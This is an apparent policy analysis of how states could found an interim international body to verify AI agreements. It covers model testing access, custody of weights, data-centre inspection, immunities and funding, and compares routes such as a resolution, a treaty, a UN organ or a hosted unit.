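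WAICO's published aims do not include verification. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body, lists the aims as wider cooperation, better access to AI technology and the promotion of safe and ethical AI. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) adds the coordination of national strategies and joint research and training. Members could agree to add verification later, but the United States would not be among them.

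It is not clear when the agreement takes effect. China's legislature approved it on 6 November (Xinhua's text of the decision, 2026), and Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported that China was the first country to do so. Russia's government then approved it by decree, as Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported on 18 November, and is to notify China, the treaty's depositary. Klerk.ru first says that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but then gives that date for the Russian decree. The second version is more likely, because two approvals would be very few to bring a treaty with 38 signatories into force.

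China seems to be doing the work of a preparatory commission itself. In June, a month before the signing, Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) relayed a Xinhua report on the government's preparations. On 10 November, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) described the organization as still preparing to become fully operational. A host that prepares an organization alone can move quickly, and other members don't have to pay for the preparations. But the host can also settle the premises, the first staff and the draft rules before other members have much say.

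Three further initiatives have no power to verify either:

- The dialogue on AI that the United States and China announced in September is a series of talks between governments.
- Under the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), each party sets up its own oversight and reports to a conference of the parties, with no international inspectors.
- The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, has 40 experts who summarize research and have no mandate to check anyone.

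In October, President Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). An international body would see those reports only if the American government or the developers passed them on.

### Proposals for verification

In July 2025 Mauricio Baker and four co-authors published *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which sets out six largely independent ways states might check each other's AI development. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The study concludes that much of the technology still has to be built or tested against determined cheating.

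The need to develop verification devices before a treaty can rely on them is a good argument for an interim body. For that work, the body would need little more than a laboratory, a budget and the capacity to sign contracts. The test-ban commission similarly had to develop and test its monitoring network long before anyone could use the results to enforce a ban.

The whistleblower approach has a legal problem that immunities do not solve. Suppose an engineer in California sends the body a file showing that her employer has exceeded a training limit. The body's officials may be immune for receiving it, but her employer could still sue her for disclosing a trade secret. American law protects people who report a suspected offence in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, but not those who report to an international secretariat. Only Congress could extend that protection,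 and other countries would have to check their own rules.

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the amount of computation used to train a model, and would verify the limits by tracking AI chips and checking what they are used for. Scher and his colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

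Neither work centres on an interim body. The draft treaty assumes that Washington and Beijing have already agreed, so the founders of an interim body could use it mainly as a list of what to prepare, such as a register of chips and methods of checking their use. They would have to find a legal basis for this work elsewhere.

### Five tasks and their legal needs

An interim AI verification body might test models, hold confidential material, inspect data centres, employ specialists and buy computing power. A body that only did research would need to do only the last two. The table shows what each task requires besides money.

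| Task | What the body would need | Who could grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Capacity to contract; immunity from lawsuits over its findings; permission to use the model | Host state for capacity; states where a developer might sue; the developer, and in practice its government |
| Holding weights or logs | Inviolable archives; protection from searches and subpoenas | States where the data are stored or where the storage company is based |
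| Inspecting data centres | Right of entry; visas; customs exemption; functional immunity for inspectors | The operator and the government of the territory |
| Hiring staff | Capacity to employ; residence permits; functional immunity; a tribunal for staff disputes | Host state; states where staff work; the International Labour Organization for its tribunal |
| Buying computing power | Capacity to contract and own property; tax and customs exemption; export licences | Host state; the state that controls exports of the chips |

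Functional immunity means immunity for official acts only.

### Access to models

To test a model, the body would sign a contract with the model's developer. It could do this in any state that recognizes its domestic legal capacity. Keeping access to the model is harder, as Britain found in 2026.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded after the first AI safety summit in 2023, tests the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and the risk of misuse, and has received some of them before their public release. On 11 October 2026 The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request that American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not share new models with the institute before release (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). According to LBC, Anthropic had stopped British officials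 from reviewing its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, and the reversal followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

The details are uncertain. The Telegraph reported the reversal, and spokespersons for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. LBC calls the American measure a ban, while Reuters describes it as a request, and it is unclear whether any legal order supported it.

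If a request was enough, the episode is more worrying for an interim body than a formal ban would have been. A developer can challenge an unlawful order in court, but it has little reason to fight a request from a government whose goodwill it needs. The institute had the legal status, staff and money it needed, but it had no promise from the American government to leave the developers free to cooperate. A headquarters agreement with a host state could not have provided that promise.

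Founders could ask for that promise directly, in a short clause obliging every member not to prevent companies on its territory from giving the body voluntary access. This would demand less of governments than a duty to open laboratories to inspection, and a government that used informal pressure to block access would be breaking an undertaking. The clause would bind the United States only if it joined, and as a member it could also oppose a testing programme from inside, because such bodies usually decide by consensus. Britain got its access back by lobbying as a close ally. A small secretariat would probably have to ask its members to lobby for it.

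Governments can also restrict access to models through export rules. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. If a similar rule returned, a developer could not lawfully send weights to Vienna without a licence, even if its contract with the body required it to. Testing the model on the developer's own servers would often avoid this problem, but the developer could then watch the tests.

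The body also needs protection when it publishes its findings. If it reported that a model helps users attack power grids, and customers cancelled their orders, the developer might sue for its losses in California. Immunity in the host state would not stop that case. The body would need a US presidential designation, which neither of the two arms-control commissions ever received.

### Weights and logs

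A body that takes custody of model weights becomes a target for theft and court orders. Making its archives legally inviolable protects the weights only from courts and officials. For example, if an employee of the developer sues over unpaid work on the model, his lawyer might seek a subpoena ordering the body to hand over its copy as evidence.

Because the model weights belong to the developer, an immunity clause that protects only the body's own documents might not cover them. Founders could borrow the wording of the 1946 UN convention, which also covers documents that an organization holds but does not own. They could also name model weights and computer logs expressly, as the Dutch agreement with the OPCW does for samples.

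If the body rents storage from an American cloud company, American authorities may be able to demand the data under the 2018 CLOUD Act, even if the servers are in Austria. The body could reduce this risk by keeping its most sensitive files on its own machines at its seat, where the host state's promise applies. For files stored elsewhere, it would also need protection in the storage company's home country.

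Logs of what a model or a data centre has done may include users' conversations, and EU data protection law restricts the transfer of personal data to international organizations as well as to countries outside the Union. Before a European company could send such logs to the body, the two sides would need safeguards that satisfy the EU rules or a way to remove the personal data.

Immunity protects the body but gives developers a reason to distrust it, because a company whose weights leaked could not sue the body in the host state's courts. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same problem with industrial secrets. It excludes the OPCW's liability for breaches of confidentiality by its staff, lets the director-general waive a staff member's immunity in serious cases, and provides a commission for disputes over breaches that involve both the organization and a state. Chemical companies had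 to accept these terms because the convention bound their governments. An AI developer that cooperates voluntarily can refuse, so an interim body might have to offer more, such as arbitration backed by an insurance fund. The body could also avoid much of the problem by never holding weights.

### Entry to data centres

Before a treaty is in force, nobody has to admit the body's inspectors. They would need permission from the operator, who controls the building, and from the government, which controls visas and customs. If the operator is a cloud company, it may need permission from the customers who rent its machines, since it usually owes them confidentiality.

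Even a supportive government could not always force an unwilling operator to accept an inspection. The United States carries out international inspections at private chemical plants under a 1998 statute, which requires the owner's consent or a judge's warrant. That statute does not cover data centres, so until Congress passed a similar one, inspecting a private American data centre would require the company's consent, even if the President supported the inspection.

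The test-ban commission's model facility agreement is a starting point for the rest, and a government can conclude one without waiting for other governments. Founders should change its rule that permanently installed equipment becomes the host government's property. The rule is tolerable for a seismometer, partly because stations in other countries can record the same explosion. But a monitoring device attached to AI chips may be the only source of evidence about what those chips do, and the government that owns it under that rule might also be the one under suspicion. The body would want to keep ownership, so that its own immunity protects the device from seizure, and to have the right to remove it.

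Satellite images require no entry, and the body could buy them under an ordinary contract. It could use them to find large construction sites, power lines and cooling equipment. The images would help it check a list of data centres, but they cannot show what the chips inside are computing.

### Staff and computing power

The host state can grant most of what the body needs as an employer. Officials' immunity should continue after they leave, because many of them would probably return to jobs in the AI industry. An early headquarters agreement would also help the body join the International Labour Organization's tribunal if its intergovernmental status was in doubt.

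Export controls can restrict what a specialist may be shown because of her nationality, even if she has immunity. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. If a Chinese member of the team examined a restricted chip design in Texas, the company that showed it to her could be breaking the law. It would need a licence, or the American government would have to exempt the body's staff. Removing her from the team would be simpler, but China might then reject the team's findings.

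For most purchases of computing power, the body needs only an ordinary capacity to contract. Tax relief also matters at this scale, because Austria's 20 per cent value-added tax would add 2 million euros to the cost of servers worth 10 million. Renting machines avoids the import formalities but gives the provider and its government a way to cut off the body's access. An American provider with an unpaid bill might also be able to sue the body in the United States, even if the president had designated it for immunity, because that immunity generally does not cover commercial activities.

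The choice of seat affects which chips the body can buy. The United States has required licences since 2022 to export its most advanced AI chips to China, so a body in Shanghai would need American approval for hardware that a body in Vienna or The Hague could probably buy more easily. A body in Europe would still depend on the US government, which can change the list of countries and chips without asking the host country.

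## How could an interim AI verification body be founded?

The chemical weapons and test-ban commissions took most of their rules from a finished treaty, but the founders of an AI body would have no such text. If they copied the New York Resolution that created the test-ban commission, as CTBTO reproduces it, and deleted every reference to the treaty, the remaining text would not define the body's members, seat or tasks, or when it would end. They could keep little more than the rules on voting, legal capacity, arrears and audits.

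A meeting to found an AI body would also have less authority than a meeting of signatories. The delegates in New York were able to set up a commission for every state that had signed the treaty or would sign it later, whereas governments founding an AI body would act only for themselves. They would have to decide who else may join and which limits the body should prepare to check. They could found it in six ways, which differ mainly in whose consent they require and which countries' courts would respect the outcome.

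### A resolution of willing states

Interested governments could call a conference and adopt a resolution, as the founders of the two commissions did. The resolution's legal force would come from their consent, which they should give in writing or through ministers because they would have no treaty signatures to rely on. The obvious candidates are the countries whose leaders signed the September statement on frontier AI. They include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, according to Hindustan Times, and Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* counts more than 30 countries behind the statement. Signing a statement costs nothing, so fewer would probably join a body that required them to contribute money.

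The test-ban signatories adopted their resolution eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature, but they could refer to the treaty when drafting it. An AI conference without a treaty would probably need several months just to agree on the body's tasks. The host state could grant the body immunities through a headquarters agreement. If the founders also required every other member to grant immunities, many governments would need a vote in parliament, and the resolution would lose its main advantage, speed.

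### A short treaty

Governments could instead sign a treaty that only creates the interim body, as they did for the refugee and health commissions of 1946. Regroup Playbook recommends civil aviation as a model for governing AI, and the UN's aviation agency also began with an interim body. In December 1944 the governments meeting in Chicago adopted both a permanent convention and an Interim Agreement, which set up a provisional organization for at most three years. The agreement took effect in June 1945, once 26 states had accepted it, and the permanent convention replaced it in April 1947.

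The United States accepted the Chicago interim agreement as an executive agreement, which a president can conclude without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A future president could join an AI body the same way. Congress would still have to provide the money, and the president could not grant the body immunities under the 1945 statute unless a treaty or an act of Congress supported American participation.

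A treaty is the strongest basis among willing states because it can oblige every party to protect the body, but it takes time to negotiate. China proposed the Shanghai organization at a conference in 2025, and Stan reported that no country had formally announced membership until 29 signed a year later. China did most of the preparation itself, so a negotiation among equals could take longer. Some governments would also use the talks to argue about the limits on AI, which the short treaty is meant to leave for later.

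### An organ of the United Nations

Under Articles 22 and 29 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly and the Security Council can each create subsidiary organs. Such an organ is part of the UN, so it needs no legal personality of its own, and the 1946 convention on the UN's immunities covers it. The United States joined that convention in 1970, so a developer in California could not sue a UN testing office unless the UN waived its immunity. None of the other routes gives as much protection in US courts.

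The Security Council can also order states to cooperate. In April 1991 it created a special commission to inspect Iraq's biological, chemical and missile programmes, and Iraq had to accept the inspections as a condition of the ceasefire. Governments lent most of the inspectors, and reports that the United States had used the commission for spying helped to discredit it. Its successor, founded in 1999, put its inspectors on the UN payroll. An AI body that borrowed experts from national agencies would attract the same suspicion.

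However, any permanent member can veto such a body. According to CNews (2026), a Russian technology news site, the American representative at the Council's September 2026 meeting on AI firmly opposed global governance of AI and any shift of responsibility to international organizations, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation. The Council is unlikely to create an AI inspectorate while the United States holds that view.

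No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but the Assembly cannot order a company or a state to open a laboratory, and it needs two-thirds of the votes cast on any budgetary question. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that in November one of the Assembly's committees approved a Russian draft on AI by 79 votes to 57. Abstentions, reported as either 42 or 47, do not count, so the draft won 58 per cent of the votes cast, which would have been too few to approve spending. The vote is only a rough guide, because the Western states objected especially to passages on sharing technology and preventing monopolies, and a proposal on verification might divide governments differently. If the Assembly approved a verification body, the United States could still withhold its share of the cost, as it did with the law of the sea commission.

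### A unit inside an existing organization

An existing organization could house the body, employ its staff and sign its contracts. The best-known example is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Robert Trager (2026) writes in a December article for *Foreign Affairs* that the G7 created it in 1989 with one short paragraph in a summit declaration. The task force has since grown from 16 members to 40.

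The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy states, provides the task force's secretariat in Paris. The task force's own members pay for the secretariat, and they include China, which does not belong to the OECD. The mandate they adopted is not meant to create legal rights or obligations, but the staff have valid contracts and immunities because the OECD employs them.

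Trager proposes a similar body for AI, which governments could found by declaration within months. It would set safety standards, review whether each state had written them into law, and publish the names of those that had not. Members could then refuse to trade AI services or chips with those states. The body would receive data from firms that supply computing power and, by agreement, from leading developers, but it would not inspect companies. It could easily check laws, which are public, but it would rely mainly on others to learn what happens inside laboratories. States would need more than this to verify a limit on training.

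If the OECD hosted the unit, it could have immunities in California without a new executive order. The United States granted immunities to the OECD's predecessor by executive order in 1950, and they now cover the OECD, so a hosted unit could share them. They would not protect most commercial activities. The OECD's members would have to agree to host the unit, but a member that abstains does not block a decision. The OECD created the International Energy Agency in 1974 although France abstained. The United States could therefore block the plan by objecting, but not by abstaining.

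The unit would also depend on its host. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects, has no legal capacity of its own, and the World Bank holds its money as trustee. As the facility grew, its secretariat wanted more independence and came into conflict with the Bank. A hosted AI body might face a similar dispute if it wanted to publish a finding that embarrassed one of its host's largest members.

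### A foundation under national law

Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, began in 2000 as an alliance of governments, UN agencies, companies and the Gates Foundation, and UNICEF housed its staff. It is now a foundation under Swiss law, and in June 2009 it made an agreement with the Swiss government that gives it immunities like those of an international organization. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, also a Swiss foundation, went further: Switzerland recognized its international legal personality, and the United States designated it for immunities in 2006, after Congress passed a special provision.

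Founders could register an AI foundation within weeks, without a conference. Immunities would take much longer. Gavi, for example, got them nine years after its launch. Until the foundation had immunities, a court in the host state could hear a claim against it and order the seizure of its computers.

Companies can sit on a foundation's board, as vaccine manufacturers do at Gavi. AI developers might open their models more readily to a body they helped run, but other governments would have less reason to believe its findings. The founders could instead give developers an advisory committee and keep them off the board. Funding is another weakness, because a foundation has donors instead of members who owe dues. When the American health secretary announced in June 2025 that the United States would stop funding Gavi, Gavi had no dues it could claim.

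### A network of national institutes

Governments could also leave the work to their own AI institutes, which would divide it by contract. In November 2024 the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and Britain, launched a network of such institutes. Each institute already has staff, money and a legal status. As part of a government, it usually has state immunity abroad, except for commercial activities.

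Countries are unequally equipped to test AI models. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, puts the annual budget of the main American testing centre at 15 million dollars and that of Britain's institute at almost 90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers only one. China has no central institute for AI safety. Several agencies supervise its companies, and many of the best Chinese experts work in private institutes that cannot demand access to a model. A foreign institute would therefore struggle to find one Chinese partner with both the skill and the authority to test Chinese models.

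The main weakness of a network is that each government examines its own companies and asks the others to trust the result. That may be enough among allies, but not between states that suspect each other of cheating.

### The routes compared

| Route | Legal source | Speed | Immunities | Funding | Access to laboratories | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Founders' consent | Months | Host state, by agreement | Dues or gifts | Consent of developer and, in practice, its government | Little authority over outsiders |
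| Short treaty | Treaty | A year or more | All parties | Dues | The same, plus what the parties promise | Slow ratification |
| General Assembly organ | Article 22 of the Charter | Months | 1946 convention, including in the United States | UN budget | Consent | Two-thirds vote on money |
| Security Council organ | Article 29 of the Charter | Days, without a veto | 1946 convention | UN budget or special funds | Compulsory if the Council orders it | Veto |
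| Hosted unit | Decision of the host organization | Months | Those of the host organization | Participants' contributions | Consent, and data from regulators | Dependence on the host |
| Foundation | Private law of one state | Weeks, but years for immunities | Host state, if it agrees | Gifts | Contract | Influence of donors and companies |
| Network | Contracts between institutes | Weeks | State immunity | National budgets | What each institute has at home | Each state checks its own companies |

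Founders can combine these routes or change from one to another. The General Assembly created the UN Industrial Development Organization as one of its own organs in 1966, and the organization became an independent agency with its own treaty in 1985. Gavi and the Global Fund both relied on a UN agency for administration before setting up their own. A unit that starts inside the OECD could move to a treaty later, provided its first contracts let a successor take them over.

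### Twenty states adopt a resolution

Suppose that twenty supporters of the September statement, including Canada, Finland, Germany and the Netherlands, choose a resolution. The United States and China stay away. The main clauses could read as follows:

1. The Commission has international legal personality. In each member state it can contract, own property and bring legal proceedings.
2. The Commission develops methods of checking limits on AI, tests models with the developer's consent, and runs monitoring equipment in any member state that agrees. It does not rule on whether a state has broken an obligation.
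3. Members pay the costs on the UN scale, adjusted for absent states. No member pays more than 22 per cent, and a member a year in arrears loses its vote.
4. The Netherlands hosts the Commission and applies the headquarters agreement provisionally from the day of signature.
5. Any state may join by written notice. No member may prevent a company on its territory from cooperating with the Commission.
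6. The Commission ends when a treaty organization takes over its work, and in any case after five years, unless two-thirds of the members extend it. A liquidator pays its debts and returns what is left to the members.

The second clause replaces the treaty as the source of the body's tasks, and it is the hardest to draft. Engineers need some idea of what a limit measures before they can build a device to check it. The founders could borrow a threshold from existing law. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Using that figure as a test case would not oblige anyone to stay below it.

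If the two sides finish the text before the first staff arrive, the fourth clause should spare the body a gap like the 380 days that the chemical weapons commission spent in The Hague without an agreement in force. The last clause sets a fixed date for the members to decide whether to continue, which the test-ban commission's members lack. If all twenty members took part, an extension would need fourteen votes, so seven members could close the body by voting against one.

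The dues depend on the formula the earlier commissions used. The UN shares below are rounded, and the example assumes the twenty states together account for 20 per cent of the UN scale. The budget is 50 million dollars, more than three times that of the American testing centre and a little over half that of Britain's institute.

| State | UN share (%) | Twenty states, no ceiling | Twenty states, 22% ceiling | United States and China join, 22% ceiling |
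|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5.7 | $14.3 million | $11.0 million | $8.0 million |
| Canada | 2.5 | $6.3 million | $6.8 million | $3.5 million |
| Finland | 0.4 | $1.0 million | $1.1 million | $0.6 million |
| United States | 22 | – | – | $11.0 million |
| China | 20 | – | – | $11.0 million |

The twenty members' shares on the UN scale total only 20 points, so each point costs 2.5 million dollars of the 50 million dollar budget. Without the ceiling, Germany would pay 28.5 per cent of the budget, a larger share than the United States pays at the UN, and its parliament would probably ask why. The ceiling cuts Germany's bill to 11 million dollars and moves 3.25 million to the other nineteen members. A small state would notice little difference, but the body would still depend heavily on Germany and would lose 11 million dollars a year if Germany stopped paying.

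These sums are small for the governments concerned, but specialists and computing power are expensive. At least at first, the founders would have to choose between a serious testing programme and serious research on monitoring devices.

### A request to a laboratory in California

If the new body asked a developer in San Francisco to let five of the body's staff test a model before release, no American law would oblige the developer to agree. According to Delo, no federal law even requires developers to report safety incidents to the government. The developer might still agree, since Regroup Playbook reports that leading laboratories have begun to give independent evaluators the same access as their own staff. The two sides would then sign a contract, and an American court would probably recognize the body's capacity to make it because Dutch law does.

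The American government could then intervene. An informal request to developers was apparently enough to end the early access of Britain's institute in 2026, and a formal order would have a wider effect. In June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a reported bypass of their safeguards, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days.

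An order of that kind would shut out nearly all of the body's testers, and a developer that could check nationality would admit only the Americans. The founders should therefore leave out the earlier commissions' rule that only members' nationals may work in the secretariat, because it would prevent them from hiring any Americans, or any Chinese citizens to test models in China.

If the test goes ahead, the five employees enter the United States on ordinary visas and have no immunity there. The president cannot grant immunity by designating the body, because the United States does not take part in it. Congress has made exceptions by special statute for a few bodies without American membership, such as the European Central Bank and the African Union, but it would have little reason to do so here.

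If the developer then sued over the team's findings, the court would treat the body like any foreign publisher. California law lets a defendant ask for early dismissal of a claim that arises from speech on a public issue, which might end the case quickly. A claim that the report broke a confidentiality clause would be harder to dismiss. The contract should therefore send disputes to arbitration in The Hague, and the body should keep no bank account or equipment in the United States.

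If the developer refuses access, the body cannot compel it, but some of its members can put pressure on the company. At a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, President Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they get access to markets. Eighteen heads of state and government and eleven AI leaders have signed the call, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Trager also points to exports, since the Netherlands could refuse to send its advanced chip-making machines to listed states. Refusing to export them to the United States would risk a trade dispute far larger than the dispute over one model.

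Article 92 of the EU's AI Act offers a more practical tool. It lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model on the EU market, demand access to it and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. If the Commission appointed members of the body's staff who met its criteria, they would have a legal claim to access, and a developer that refused would risk a fine. However, this power does not help with models that a company uses only internally, and a developer could keep its model off the EU market. The experts would also work for the Commission, under its confidentiality rules.

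### Reasons to found early

The best argument for acting now is that verification methods take much longer to develop than a treaty takes to sign. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientific experts to study how states could work together to detect nuclear explosions. Negotiations on the test-ban treaty began only in 1994, by which time the group had run two large trials of a seismic network. The New York Resolution later assigned the third trial to the commission. Without those eighteen years of work, the negotiators would have had far less evidence of what a monitoring network could detect.

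Doubt about verification is also one of the main objections to limits on AI. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), opponents argue that the United States could not verify that China was slowing down too, and so must race. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the necessary technical and governance tools. Twenty other governments could start on the technical tools without waiting for the United States.

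An existing body can also respond quickly when governments suddenly want action. Trager recalls that the Financial Action Task Force adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Something similar could happen after a serious AI accident. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight". To meet that deadline, governments would have to start work on the oversight before they had finished the framework.

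An interim AI body might spend five years developing the wrong device, because the seismologists knew what they were looking for, whereas there is no agreement on whether an AI treaty would limit computing power, dangerous capabilities or the number of chips. But some tools would be useful under almost any treaty, such as a reliable way to identify chips or to prove that the model a company deploys is the one that testers examined.

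The seismologists, however, had no legal personality. They were national experts who met in Geneva and used equipment that their governments paid for. If the task is research, a network of institutes can do it now, and a new organization would add administrative work, such as running a headquarters, auditing accounts and settling disputes over dues. A separate legal person is worth creating when the work involves things that no single government should control, such as monitoring devices in several countries or confidential data from competing companies. The founders could therefore begin with a network and adopt the resolution when the first device is ready for a trial abroad.

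### Reasons to wait

Twenty states cannot grant access to laboratories outside their territory, so the body would have a weak mandate where the most capable models are. Chatham House considers the two leading powers unlikely to help. The United States has no incentive to accept international constraints on an industry it can regulate itself, and China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

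China's objection is partly technical, and an interim body could work on it. A device that records how much computation a group of chips performs need not reveal the weights of the model they are training. If engineers could show this convincingly in a Dutch or Canadian data centre, Chinese negotiators would have one less reason to refuse. No device can change the American position, because it is about who should regulate the industry. Trager is more hopeful and expects both countries to join a standards body if their trading partners do, though he does not ask them to admit inspectors.

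Critics can also point to the number of existing bodies and groups. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that many experts expected overlapping institutions instead of a single global one, and their prediction has proved correct. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Three of the partners, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, had also backed the September statement and might hesitate to join a body that Washington disliked. The United States and China are setting up their own emergency channel for AI incidents, which was not yet working in mid-November.

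Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* describes two proposals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposes mandatory outside testing, with legal power to block a release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes a testing body funded by the industry. Both would create American institutions. If Congress set one up, developers would have a good excuse to refuse to work with the international body.

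None of these bodies checks whether states keep to a limit on AI, so an interim verification body would not duplicate them. But it would compete with them for the same few specialists, and a government with a small foreign ministry can follow only a limited number of organizations. The founders could reduce these burdens by meeting alongside the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose next session is due in May 2027, and by asking national institutes to do most of the testing.

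The last objection is that an interim body might take the place of the treaty. Ministers could point to it as proof that they had acted, and companies could cite its voluntary tests when they opposed binding ones. The test-ban commission gives this objection some support. American agencies receive data from its monitoring stations although the United States has never ratified the test-ban treaty, so the country has less to gain by ratifying. However, the states that block that treaty have much stronger reasons not to ratify, such as their rivals' arsenals, and it is hard to believe that any of them would have ratified if the commission had closed.

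The expiry clause is the best protection against this. If the members see no prospect of a treaty after five years, they must vote openly to keep paying, and the body closes unless two-thirds agree. The clause might close a useful body too early, or members could extend the body out of habit. The Financial Action Task Force worked under fixed terms for thirty years, and its members renewed it each time until they gave it an open-ended mandate in 2019.
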